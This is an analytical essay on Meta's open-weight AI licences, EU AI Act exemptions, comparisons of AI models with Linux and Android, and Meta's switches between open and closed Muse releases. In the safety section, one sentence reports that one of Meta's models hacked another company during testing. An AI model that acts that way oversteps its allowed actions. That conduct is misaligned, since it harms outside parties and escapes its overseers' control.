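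The acceptable use policy is the easiest to defend of the terms that fail the open-source definition. Many people would like a developer to forbid the use of its model for weapons, even if the model then can't be called open source. The threshold for large companies and the exclusion of Europeans have no comparable safety purpose, since a company isn't more likely to misuse a model because it has 700 million users or is based in Europe.

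### What the label is worth

In its FAQ, Meta responds to the question of whether Llama is open source by calling the licence "a bespoke commercial license" that balances openness with responsibility, without answering yes or no. Zuckerberg, however, presented Llama as open source throughout his 2024 letter.

Companies have good reasons to want the stronger label. Many corporate legal departments have already approved MIT and Apache 2.0, so an engineer can start work the same day, whereas somebody has to read a custom licence first. The label also attracts governments that worry about dependence. Alibaba's chairman told an audience in Turin in October 2026 that open source was Europe's only route to independence (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). Lambert thinks complicated custom licences are an unnecessary risk for a lab trying to win users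 back.

The open-source label can also have legal value. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. Article 53 exempts developers from this requirement if they release their models under a free and open-source licence, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

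The exemption also has limits. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a licence doesn't count as open source for this purpose if it restricts use above a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The Llama licences do the first and the Muse Model License does the second. Constantin writes that the exemption "is built around" the split Meta makes between a weaker open model and its strongest model, which it keeps closed. That seems right for Muse Glimmer but not for Muse Spark Open.

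The exemption doesn't cover models with what the Act calls systemic risk, whatever their licence. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. With 42 billion active parameters, a developer would reach the limit at about 40 trillion tokens:

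6 × (42 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵

Meta trained one of its Llama 4 models on roughly that many tokens, so Muse Spark Open may well be over the limit even before counting its later training. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption stops "exactly where frontier models start", so the law gives developers no relief for publishing the models that matter most to the balance of power. Excluding those models is defensible, because a permissive licence doesn't make a dangerous model safer, but it makes the exemption a weak reason to publish a frontier model.

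### Rivals, hosts and everyone else

The terms hardly affect most individuals and small companies. A shop that uses Muse Spark Open to answer customers' emails must add a label and avoid the forbidden uses, but it doesn't have to pay Meta or tell Meta anything. For these users, premise 3 of the executives' argument is close to true in law as well as in practice.

Zuckerberg argues that powerful institutions should check one another, but the 700 million clause excluded the large rivals best able to check Meta. The clause did little to weaken Google, which has its own models. It mattered more for a company like Snap, a direct competitor of Meta that had around 850 million monthly users in 2024 and no frontier model. Snap would have needed Meta's permission to use Llama even in a tool for its own staff.

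Zuckerberg defended the clause to investors in July 2023, saying that if companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google resold Llama, Meta should get part of the revenue. He told Patel much the same in 2024, and said that the aim wasn't to stop these companies from using Llama. Meta lists all three companies' clouds among Llama's hosts, and court papers in a copyright case against Meta later showed that Meta received a share of some hosts' revenue.

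The argument is fair when applied to resale, because a cloud company that pays nothing towards training can undercut the developer, and a developer that earns nothing may stop releasing models. But it doesn't justify Meta's clause, which covered every use by a very large company and let Meta refuse for any reason. If Riley describes the Muse Model License correctly, it fits the argument better, because it requires payment only from companies that sell access. But its threshold of $20 million a year is low, so it also covers specialist hosts that aren't very large companies.

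Terms for hosts also affect the customers who rent the model from them. In the earlier invented example of a hundred small firms, competing clouds pushed the price of renting a free model down to their cost of $20, and 80 firms bought it. Suppose the developer now charges every cloud a fee of *f* dollars per customer. The price rises to 20 + *f*, the number of customers falls to 80 − *f*, and the developer earns *f*(80 − *f*). It earns the most when *f* is $40. Customers then pay $60 and only 40 firms buy, as when a single cloud company had the free model to itself. A developer that can charge every host can therefore cancel the savings that competition among hosts would have brought customers.

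Meta can't go nearly that far at present. Hosts below the threshold owe Meta nothing, and all of them can offer other models that carry no fee. So the protection customers get from Muse Spark Open depends partly on other developers' licences.

### DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi

| Model | Licence | Who needs a separate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | MIT | Nobody |
| Qwen2.5-72B, from Alibaba (2024) | Custom | Companies with more than 100 million monthly users |
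| Qwen3, from Alibaba (2025) | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| Kimi K2, from Moonshot (2025) | MIT with a label for very large products | Nobody |
| Kimi K3, from Moonshot (2026) | Custom | Sellers of access to models with revenue above $20 million over 12 months |
| Muse Glimmer (2026) | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| Muse Spark Open (2026) | Muse Model License | Probably hosts with revenue above $20 million over 12 months |

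The MIT licence is even shorter than Apache 2.0 and requires people only to keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek has used it since R1, but Moonshot's terms have become stricter. Moonshot asked the biggest users of Kimi K2 only for a label, then required large hosts of the much stronger Kimi K3 to negotiate. Meta made the same distinction between Glimmer and Muse Spark Open. Perhaps developers are generous with a model until hosting it is lucrative enough that many hosts would pay for it. If so, licences will probably get stricter as open models approach the frontier, unless DeepSeek's example forces other developers to match its terms.

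### Enforcement, and whether a court would help

Meta has seldom enforced its terms in public. When the first LLaMA leaked in March 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to websites that shared the weights or tools for downloading them, but copies kept circulating. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta said this use was unauthorised but could do little more, because the researchers already had the weights.

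Smaller breaches are common. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a version of Llama on R1's answers and called it DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, although Meta's licence says that such a name must begin with "Llama". Nvidia followed the rule with its Llama Nemotron models. Lambert writes that almost no one complies with the labelling rules, and expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations of the Muse licence. Meta would have trouble finding lesser violations, since it can't see how people use a downloaded model.

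A court might not help Meta much either. Developers of ordinary open-source software can rely on copyright, because a person wrote the code and copying it without a valid licence is infringement. In the United States, copyright protects only works with a human author, as an appeals court confirmed in 2025 in a case about an AI-generated picture. Meta's engineers choose the training data and design the model, but an automatic process sets the model's 816 billion numbers. No American court has settled whether anyone owns a copyright in the result.

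If copyright doesn't protect the model weights, Meta would have to enforce its licence as a contract, which might work. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an American appeals court enforced the licence on a database of telephone listings even though it assumed the listings had no copyright. But in 2022 another appeals court held that copyright law overrode a contract claim by the lyrics site Genius, which had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of use.

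A contract also binds only people who agreed to it. The Llama licence treats using the model as agreement, but American courts usually want evidence that a person had notice of the terms. Someone who clicked "I Accept" on Meta's site would find it hard to deny having had notice, but someone who got the file from a friend, or trained a model on Llama's answers found on a website, would have a much better defence.

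Even a clear court win against a developer in Shenzhen might be worth little to Meta, because disputes under the licence go to California's courts and Meta would still have to collect the money in China. Meta's position is strongest against a large American host, which advertises the model publicly, has revenue that Meta can claim a share of, and will probably want Meta's help when Meta releases its next model.

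## Whether AI models are like Linux and Android

Executives who defend open weights often compare AI models to Linux, a free operating system that many companies develop together. Linux dates from 1991 and now runs most internet servers, so if AI follows the same path, closed models will eventually lose. Fewer executives mention Android, Google's phone operating system, although it may be a better guide to what happens when one company gives software away.

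### How the executives make the comparison

In his July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg recalled that the big technology companies once spent heavily on their own closed versions of Unix, an older operating system. Developers adopted Linux because it was cheaper and they could change it, and over time it became more advanced and more secure than any closed Unix. He expected AI to develop similarly. If only Meta used Llama, he wrote, other people wouldn't build tools for it, and Meta would do no better than the sellers of closed Unix.

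He also complained about Apple, which decides what apps can do on an iPhone. When Llama 3.1 came out, he said it was "a little bit soul-crushing" to build a good feature and then hear that Meta couldn't ship it, according to Cheung's *Exclusive interview with Mark Zuckerberg*. AppleInsider's *Meta reignites its fight with Apple over platform power* reports that in 2025 he gave the example of Apple blocking Facebook's plans for its own mobile platform and telling the company, "You can't have a platform within a platform". Apple says such rules protect users' privacy and the system's integrity.

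The Apple story is a good reason for Meta to have its own model but a weaker reason to publish it, because even a closed Muse Spark frees Meta from depending on OpenAI or Google. Publishing the weights gives other companies the same freedom, but only in the model they use. A startup that runs Muse Spark Open still needs Apple to approve its iPhone app.

At the start of the industry letter of July 2026, its signatories write that open-source pioneers in the 1980s challenged the belief that software would advance only under companies' tight control. They add that open-source software now supports most of the internet, and that the United States faces "a similar choice" with AI. The Linux Foundation, which supports Linux's development, is one of the signatories. Huang shared the letter in his first post on X, according to *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

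The history differs a little from the letter's version. Kelkar explains in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history* that computer makers commonly gave customers the source code in the early decades. Even Unix was fairly open at first. AT&T, which owned it, didn't know what to do with it and licensed it to universities for between $150 and $800. But AT&T restricted teaching from the source code in 1979, and after the government broke up the company in 1984, AT&T sold Unix as a commercial product.

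That is an awkward precedent for Meta, which also gave its models away when it wasn't in the business of selling them. Linux's developers wrote new code rather than rely on AT&T's generosity, and they released it under a licence that no single company could change.

Of the executives, Eddie Wu of Alibaba makes the comparison to Android most clearly. In a speech on 24 September 2025, translated in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he called large models the next operating system, through which people would reach tools and other software. That was his reason for making Qwen open. He also predicted that only five or six cloud platforms worldwide would be able to run AI at the necessary scale, and he wants Alibaba's to be one of them. He therefore expects free models to spread widely while the computing they run on is concentrated in a few platforms.

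Zuckerberg prefers the comparison with Linux, but journalists have compared his plan with Android. The NZ Herald says Meta hoped to gain the kind of influence over the technology world that Android gives Google over phones. In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg names neither system and mentions only "widely deployed open source systems" and their security record.

### Source code and weights

Programmers write Linux as source code, text that other programmers can read. Another program turns it into a file that a computer can run. Someone with only the finished file can use it, but will struggle to work out how it does something or to change it. Linux's developers publish the source, so anyone with the skill can correct a line and rebuild the system.

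Model weights are closer to a finished program than to its source code, and developers usually withhold much of what went into them. Mozilla found that none of the 16 notable open releases it checked included the information about training data that the definition of open source AI requires. According to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*, Muse Glimmer's users can change the model but don't get everything that went into it.

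Meta trained Glimmer by distillation from its larger proprietary model, Muse Spark, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Even an outsider with Meta's code and data would have needed Muse Spark's answers to repeat the training.

Comparing weights to a finished program somewhat understates how easily they can be adapted, though. Changing an ordinary program without its source code is slow, specialised work. People can't read weights as they would source code, but a hospital can still fine-tune a model on a few thousand examples without understanding any of the numbers inside.

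### Who writes Linux, and who can stop it

Version 6.19 of the Linux kernel, the core of the system, came out on 8 February 2026. It contained 14,344 sets of changes by 2,141 developers, a record number, and 333 of them had never contributed before, according to *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026). Willie, a Linux administrator, estimates that corporate developers at more than 1,780 organisations made 84.3 percent of the changes in 2025. Intel made the most changes, followed by Google.

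More than 100 maintainers each look after their own collection of changes to Linux, and one person, normally Linus Torvalds, who started the project, combines them into the official version. His power is limited because if he began refusing good changes, Intel, Google and everyone else could copy the code and carry on under somebody else.

The developers have also planned for losing Torvalds. Williams (2026) proposed "a plan for a plan" in *Documentation* that January. *Linux kernel project continuity*, part of the kernel's documentation, now names who would organise the search for Torvalds's successor, and records that other people did his job for one release in 2018.

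No group of outside maintainers is in a position to produce the next full generation of Meta's Llama models, so Meta could retire Llama, which neither Intel nor Google could do to Linux. The Nightly judged in August 2026 that Llama seemed to be heading for retirement.

The difference comes partly from how people improve Linux and open-weight models. Suppose a hospital finds a fault in how Linux handles a scanner. Its programmer sends in a ten-line correction, a maintainer reads it, and every later version includes it. Now suppose the hospital finds that Muse Spark Open misreads certain drug doses. It can fine-tune its own copy, but this changes a very large number of weights at once, and nobody can check those changes line by line as they would code. People sometimes combine versions of a model by averaging their weights, but this works reliably only when the versions share a starting point.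 When Meta trains a new base model, it won't include the hospital's fix unless Meta has the training examples and uses them.

Cost is the other obstacle. Two thousand programmers can each write a small piece of Linux at their own desk, but Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars. So far, one company usually pays for each run, and that company decides what to train and whether to release it.

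Konwinski prefers to compare AI with the internet's protocols, the shared rules by which computers exchange data. He points out that telecom and computing companies had every incentive to close the early internet, and that people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee kept it open through specific decisions. That supports his view that openness is a choice. But anyone could cheaply write software that followed the protocols, and AI has no equivalent.

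### What Linux's licence requires

Linux's licence, the GNU General Public License, lets anyone run, change and sell the system. But a company that gives people a modified version, for example inside a router, must also offer them its source code under the same terms. Thousands of people and companies own the copyright in parts of the kernel, so none of them can put the whole kernel under stricter terms.

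The main licences for open-weight models do not require companies to share their improvements, so a company can profit from a model and build on its ideas without giving anything back to the public. Apache 2.0 and MIT have no such requirement, and Meta's own licences restrict some users without requiring anyone to share improvements. For example, when the startup Cursor built on one of Moonshot's Kimi models, Moonshot's terms did not require it to publish the result.

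Copying Linux's licence wouldn't completely solve this. The duty to share applies only when a company hands over a copy of the software, so a cloud company can run a modified Linux on its own machines without sharing its changes. Most people use large models this way, on machines run by a company. A licence for models would have to cover hosting too, as some open-source licences for ordinary software already do.

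Even an AI model fully equivalent to Linux might spread power less than Zuckerberg suggests. Linux ended the dominance of the companies that sold closed Unix. But Amazon and Google built their clouds on it, Microsoft's cloud customers use it heavily, and those three companies now dominate cloud computing. Kelkar argues that the free software movement set out to free computer users and ended up freeing developers. A free model could similarly help a software company a great deal while leaving its customers as dependent on it as before.

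### How Google kept control of Android

In 2005 Google bought the company that made Android, which uses the Linux kernel. Google publishes the source code of each new version, so a phone maker can download Android, change it and sell phones that run its own version, known as a fork. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018) put Android's share at about 80 percent of smart mobile devices, both in Europe and worldwide.

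But the published code covers only a phone's basic features. Google's own apps are proprietary, including the Play Store, which accounted for more than 90 percent of app downloads on Android devices outside China. Phone makers told the Commission they had to have the store because customers expected to find it on a new phone and couldn't lawfully download it themselves. Google could therefore set conditions, and the Commission objected to three kinds of agreement.

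| Agreement | What the phone maker promised | What it got | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | To install Google Search and the Chrome browser | The Play Store | Commission won |
| Anti-fragmentation | To sell no device with a version of Android that Google hadn't approved | Permission to install Google Search and the Play Store | Commission won |
| Revenue share | To install no rival search service on an agreed range of devices | Part of Google's advertising revenue | Google won in 2022 |

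The anti-fragmentation agreements matter most for the comparison with AI. A company that sold a single phone with an unapproved fork could lose the Play Store for all its other phones. Amazon was legally free to make Fire OS, its own version of Android, but the Commission found that the agreements kept several large manufacturers from selling devices with it.

Google argued that it needed the conditions to earn back its investment and to stop Android from splitting into incompatible versions. The Commission answered that Google already made billions from the Play Store and didn't need to ban forks to set technical standards for phones that carried its apps.

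The Commission also examined whether preinstalling an app changes what people use. In 2016, Android users made more than 95 percent of their searches with Google, which came preinstalled on their devices. On Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing, Google's share was under 25 percent. Few people bought Windows phones, and those who did may have liked Microsoft's products more than most people did, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect. But the gap is so large that preinstallation must explain a good part of it.

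In July 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion. In September 2022 the EU's General Court rejected the finding on revenue share agreements and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. Google appealed again and lost on 2 July 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026). The Court of Justice accepted that people tend to stay with apps already on their phones, and that Google hadn't shown that quality or users' preferences alone explained their behaviour. Google maintains that Android gives people choice, but it can't appeal any further (Horne, *Google loses final fight over $4.7 billion Android antitrust fine*, 2026).

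### Whether Android helps the executives or their critics

Android helps the critics more, because it shows that a company can publish code and still control the market around it, as Google did through the parts it kept closed. The executives can fairly point out that Android also let many manufacturers sell cheap phones without writing an operating system, and that the Commission said it had no objection to open source as such.

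Huawei's experience supports both sides. In May 2019 the US government restricted American companies' dealings with the Chinese phone maker. Huawei could keep using Android's published code, but Google could no longer license its apps for Huawei's new phones. Huawei kept selling well in China, where phones didn't have Google's services anyway, but its sales abroad collapsed. The government couldn't take away Huawei's access to Android's code, but in most countries that code wasn't enough to sell a phone without Google's apps.

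Model developers would find it harder to do what Google did with Android. Phone users want the store with the most apps, and app developers want the store with the most users, so the leading store gets stronger. A business that uses a model to process invoices gains little from other businesses using the same one. Meta advertised how easily developers could move their software from OpenAI's service to its own. If models stay this easy to switch between, no model developer will have the kind of leverage the Play Store gives Google.

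Agents could change that. An agent that books travel and answers messages needs access to other companies' services, and it becomes more useful as it learns about its owner. Fortune reports that Meta wants the Muse models to power an assistant in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and its smart glasses. Only Meta can decide which agents work inside WhatsApp, even though anyone can download Muse Spark Open.

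Meta has already used that power. In October 2025 it changed WhatsApp's business terms to ban general-purpose chatbots other than its own, starting in January 2026. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025, and Meta has made exceptions in some countries after regulators stepped in. A company that wanted to offer a chatbot on WhatsApp could have made almost the same complaint about Meta that Zuckerberg makes about Apple.

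### Fine-tuning, competition and PyTorch

Defenders of the Linux comparison can reply that outsiders do improve open models. Zuckerberg told Cheung that he was most excited about people using Llama 3.1 to fine-tune and distil their own models. By September 2025, according to Wu, people had made more than 170,000 models from Qwen. That count is a poor measure of quality, since it can include many small adjustments and near-copies. DeepSeek's version of Llama is a better example. DeepSeek, a Chinese rival of Meta, trained it on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The training made Meta's model better at reasoning, and DeepSeek published the result for everyone, including Meta.

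Distillation also lets developers pass on a model's abilities without sharing their data or code. The July letter's signatories place it in the same tradition as open-source software, and Zuckerberg calls models' ability to learn from one another an important principle of the open-source ecosystem. Distillation is probably AI's closest equivalent to programmers borrowing each other's code. It doesn't strictly require open weights, but the owner of a closed model can cut off anyone who tries to distil it.

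A different reply is that competition can substitute for shared authorship. Open-weight AI has many projects, each with one main author, whereas Linux is one project with many authors. If Meta stops publishing, people can turn to DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral or Amazon. That works well when developers stop for separate reasons. If each of five developers independently has a one in four chance of stopping next year, the chance that all five stop is only about 0.1 percent.

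But developers may also stop for the same reason. If there is a 10 percent chance of something that makes all five stop together, such as a new law or a sharp rise in the cost of training, the total chance that all five stop rises to about 10 percent. Several of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, so one decision by the Chinese government could affect all of those developers. Linux is less exposed to this risk because people in many countries already have everything they need to continue it.

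Meta has also given up control of important AI software before. In September 2022 it moved PyTorch, its widely used tool for building models, to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation* (2022) lists representatives of AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia on the governing board. PyTorch (2022) said the board would make the business decisions, while the people who maintain the code would continue to make the technical ones.

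This is evidence that Meta will share control when it gains from a common standard. But PyTorch is source code, which outsiders can improve a few lines at a time, and Meta didn't sell it. The foundation also didn't have to find billions of dollars for each new version. Meta hasn't handed over Llama or Muse in the same way, and Muse now earns the company money.

### What a release would need

For the Linux comparison to hold, a release would need more than downloadable weights. The last row of the table comes from Android.

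| What it would need | Nearest example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Everything required to rebuild the model | A Swiss public consortium's model, released with its data and training code | Ability close to the frontier |
| A duty to share improved versions | Linux's own licence | A widely used equivalent for models that also covers hosting |
| A way for outsiders' work to reach the next version | DeepSeek's improved Llama | A developer that regularly accepts such work |
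| No single owner who can end the project | The PyTorch Foundation | Money for training |
| No essential service on one company's terms | Muse Glimmer, which runs on a laptop without Meta | Access to apps such as WhatsApp for anyone's agent |

Mozilla's report mentions the Swiss model, which the consortium trained on public supercomputers. The Swiss example shows that a group can meet the first condition if it accepts a weaker model.

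Money is the hardest part, though the sums aren't impossible. If a training run cost $2 billion and the 270 or so signatories of the July letter split the bill equally, each would pay about $7.4 million. Amazon could easily afford that, but many of the startups couldn't. The large companies would therefore have to pay more, and would probably want more say in return.

Companies would also need a reason to pay for a shared training run. Intel writes code for Linux partly because somebody has to make Intel's chips work with it, and no rival will do that for free. Sharing the cost of training brings no similar benefit, because a company that contributed nothing could download the same model.

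## How Meta moved from open to closed models and partly back

Without shared funding, people who use open-weight models depend on what each developer chooses to release. Meta has changed its mind about what to release more publicly than any other developer. It published its best models in 2024, kept its best model closed in April 2026, and since August 2026 has published weaker models while selling access to stronger ones.

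### From the promises of 2024 to the letter of July 2025

In his July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg predicted that from 2025 the Llama models would be "the most advanced in the industry" (quoted in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*). He also thought Meta would lose little by giving them away, because AI was so competitive that publishing a model "isn't giving away a massive advantage" over the next best ones (quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*). He had told Patel that April that his main reservation was about a model with qualitatively new abilities.

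Llama 4, released in April 2025, fell well short of the prediction. Critics alleged that Meta had trained it on the answers to benchmark tests, which Meta denied. But the version that ranked near the top of LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers, was not the version Meta had published. Meta was still training the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, and later postponed its release. In June, Meta bought its stake in Scale AI and hired that company's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run its AI work. His new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, started again almost from scratch.

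Zuckerberg published a short letter called "Personal Superintelligence" on 30 July 2025. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to give everyone their own, whereas others in the industry wanted to direct it centrally and automate all valuable work. He mentioned open source only once, writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In the next sentence he wrote that a free society requires giving people as much power as possible. He evidently still wanted to spread power, but he no longer treated publishing weights as the obvious way to do it.

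He played down the change to investors that day, pointing out that Meta had never published everything it made. But he gave two reasons for caution besides safety. Some models were getting too big for most outsiders to run, and he wondered whether publishing those would mainly help Meta's competitors.

### Muse Spark stays closed

For the next year Meta published only smaller or specialised models. In September 2025, for example, its research lab released the weights of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter programming model, for research use only.

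Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's division, on 8 April 2026 without its weights. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta also withheld its code and architecture but hoped to open-source future versions. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta didn't disclose its number of parameters either. Anyone could use Muse Spark for free in Meta's chatbot, but only selected partners could build products on it. This worried developers who had built projects on Llama.

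In May, Wang called Muse Spark "not suitable for open sourcing". This went further than Meta's April statement, because it implied a problem with publishing this particular model, not just a decision to wait. Two months later, Meta began charging businesses for access to version 1.1.

### The promise of August and the release of October

Meta hadn't published any Muse model when it signed the industry letter in favour of open weights in late July 2026. It released its first, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August, the day of Zuckerberg's long essay. The model has 30 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), which makes it less than a twentieth the size of the one Meta opened in October.

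More importantly, Meta said that day that it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Nolan described the model as Meta's most advanced on the market. Publishing it immediately would have returned Meta to its 2024 practice of letting outsiders download its best model.

Instead, Meta released the stronger Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September. Wang called it the company's biggest jump in performance yet and said it was ahead of any Chinese model. Constantin reported that Meta hadn't decided whether to publish 1.3's weights but still planned to publish 1.2's. On 12 October, Meta released two closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Three days later, 66 days after the promise, it released its version of 1.2 as Muse Spark Open.

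| Model | Date | Weights | Meta's best released model at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Open | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | Open | Yes |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | Yes |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Open | No |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September 2026 | Closed at release | Yes |
| Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | Closed | Yes |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Open | No |

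Meta kept its promise, but the delay made the promise less valuable. By October, Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer one of the two best models Meta sold.

The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reports that Wang called Muse Spark Open "the most capable US open-weight model to date". He was right, but Amazon released a more capable one, Ergo, less than seven weeks later. Meta also wrote in its announcement that "we want everyone to have access to the best models", which is hard to reconcile with what it had kept closed three days earlier.

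Wang was more direct about this than the announcement, saying that the open models weren't Meta's most capable and that he hoped users would later scale up, presumably to the models Meta sells. He gave "security and performance" as the reasons Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

### Safety as the explanation

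Zuckerberg raised safety concerns before Meta closed any models, so he didn't invent them afterwards as an excuse. Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and tested it under its scaling framework, the company's rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. A company with purely commercial motives might have skipped this work. Meta said the model met the framework's thresholds for the most severe risks. The training and testing probably took some of the 66 days.

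The training doesn't seem to have reduced the model's ability much. Muse Spark Open scored about one point lower than version 1.2 on Artificial Analysis' index. Some observers thought the training had broken the model because it came out after version 1.3 and scored lower, but Lambert argues that they should have compared it with 1.2.

A recent incident also gives Meta good reason to think twice before releasing a model's weights and giving up the ability to switch it off. The Straits Times reported that one of Meta's models had hacked another company during testing.

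But safety doesn't explain Meta's choice of which models to publish very well. In April, the first Muse Spark was fourth on Artificial Analysis' index with 52 points, against 57 for the leaders, and Meta admitted it was weak at coding and working as an agent. It did lead on some health tests, so Meta may have been worried about biology. Still, the model was hardly the qualitative change that Zuckerberg had described to Patel, and six months later Meta published a more capable model from the same family.

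Which models Meta keeps closed has changed with its own product line. Muse Spark 1.2 was closed in August, when it was Meta's best model, and open by October, when it no longer was. If safety were the main reason for keeping models closed, one would expect Meta to set a fixed limit on ability and publish any model below it.

The newest abilities may be the most dangerous because nobody has had time to prepare for them, so a developer might reasonably hold back each new model for a few months while defenders use it to fix their systems. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos. But Meta promised in August to open its best model within weeks, which suggests it didn't think a long delay was necessary.

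Meta's judgement is also difficult for outsiders to check. On the day of the release, Meta published detailed results in the model card, a document that describes a model and its tests, but said the full evaluation report would follow. The weights were therefore already public, and could not be taken back, before anyone could read that report.

### Money as the explanation

Meta has spent far more on Muse than it can expect to recover through goodwill. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), a joint interview with Wang, Zuckerberg said that at the end of 2025 Meta had decided to spend $100 billion or $200 billion before it had seen the models. He recalled asking Wang whether he was sure it would work.

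He has also changed his mind about how much a lead is worth. In 2024 he thought that publishing a model did not give away a massive advantage. In the August 2026 essay on Meta's site, he wrote that people always want the most advanced model, so "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He was discussing competition between countries, but his reason applies equally to companies. A developer that believes this will want to sell a model for at least a couple of months before giving it away, which is about how long Meta waited with Muse Spark 1.2.

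The way Meta sells Wonder also fits this pattern. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), developers can pay to use the basic model through the API, while Wonder Full is for subscribers to Muse Code, the company's programming tool. Subscribers will also get Wonder first in Muse, Meta's personal agent. Meta says it will later use Wonder to develop specialised models for everyone.

Wang's hope that users will scale up supports the same conclusion. A developer who learns to build with Muse Spark Open has less to learn when moving to Wonder, so the open model works as a free sample. This is an ordinary business strategy, but it works only as long as the open model is worse than Wonder.

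This explanation is harder to apply to April 2026, when Meta wasn't yet charging for Muse Spark and so had no sales to protect. Meta may have been planning to charge, and *Life After Llama* concluded at the time that it was positioning itself to compete for business customers. Or it may not have wanted to show competitors how its rebuilt system worked, a worry Zuckerberg had mentioned to investors.

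Meta could also afford to become more open again if it earned its money elsewhere. At a company conference in September, Zuckerberg said Muse would be free for "a huge number of tokens" and that Meta expected to profit from "a small fee from transactions" (Reece, 2026, *Muse’s mission*). If most of the income came from purchases through the agent, Meta would lose very little by publishing an older model, though it might lose more by publishing its newest one, which rival agents could then use.

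### Competition as the explanation

Llama 4's reception gave Meta a reason to stop releasing open models for a while. An open model brings influence to the company that made it only if people want to build on it, and by 2026 many developers preferred Chinese models. Meta could reasonably decide to rebuild its technology before publishing anything else. Zuckerberg gave a similar explanation in August 2026, when he wrote that Meta would resume some open releases now that Superintelligence Labs was "up and running".

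Competition seems to explain Meta's partial return to open models better than its earlier move away from them. Meta made its August promise less than four weeks after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, while Washington was discussing restrictions on Chinese models. Nolan thinks Meta hoped open models would set it apart from American rivals and give it a political argument for support from users and the government. Wang himself argues for open models on national grounds. He expects open-source AI to dominate the industry, wants its centre to be in the United States, and would be pleased to see Chinese developers build on Muse Spark Open.

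The October timing fits as well. Lambert points out that Meta released a stronger model after Reflection and Mistral had announced their models' scores but before they had published the weights. Being first mattered more than usual that week because American customers had been waiting for a good open model that wasn't Chinese.

But Kimi K3 can't have been Meta's original reason for returning to open releases. Axios reported in April that Meta planned to resume them, three months before Moonshot's model appeared. K3 may have made Meta move faster or choose a bigger model to open, and the political argument was certainly more useful after K3 appeared.

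Money probably best explains why Meta keeps its strongest model closed, and competition explains why it returned to open weights when it did. Safety probably accounts for the extra training and part of the delay. Wang's other reason, "performance", is harder to interpret. If he meant that Wonder is too big for outsiders to run, that is true for people with a desktop computer but not for commercial hosts, seven of which were ready to offer Muse Spark Open on its first day.

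### Open weights for models below the best

Since August 2026, Meta has published only models that are weaker than the ones it sells. Lambert ranks Wonder level with GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, so Wonder is probably about 14 points ahead of Muse Spark Open on Artificial Analysis' index.

The gap may be wider on unfamiliar work. Meta compared Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had trained them for and tasks it hadn't. Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than its scores on the familiar ones would have predicted. Meta attributes this to Wonder's larger and stronger base model, and says further training carries over better to new problems when the base is strong. People who fine-tune Muse Spark Open start from the weaker base.

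This gap matters little for ordinary business uses. But Zuckerberg's main argument is about keeping the strongest systems in check, and older models help with that only if the newest ones aren't much better.

Meta published a model 66 days late. At the rate of progress Mozilla measured for closed models, that delay puts the model behind by a factor of only 1.3. If ability doubled every two weeks, the same delay would put it behind by a factor of 26.

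### Selling a model and keeping it private

Zuckerberg described the most dangerous scenario as one in which labs keep powerful models "for themselves", however much a lab "rationalizes this activity in terms of responsibility and safety". Two months later, Wang gave security as one of his reasons for not opening Meta's best technology. This seems to contradict Zuckerberg's warning, though that depends on what "for themselves" means.

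| What a lab does with its best model | Who can use it | Can the lab cut them off? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it for its own staff | Nobody else | There is nobody to cut off |
| Offers it to chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos | The partners | Yes |
| Sells access to the public, as Meta does with Wonder | Anyone who pays and follows the rules | Yes |
| Publishes the weights | Anyone with the hardware or a host | No |

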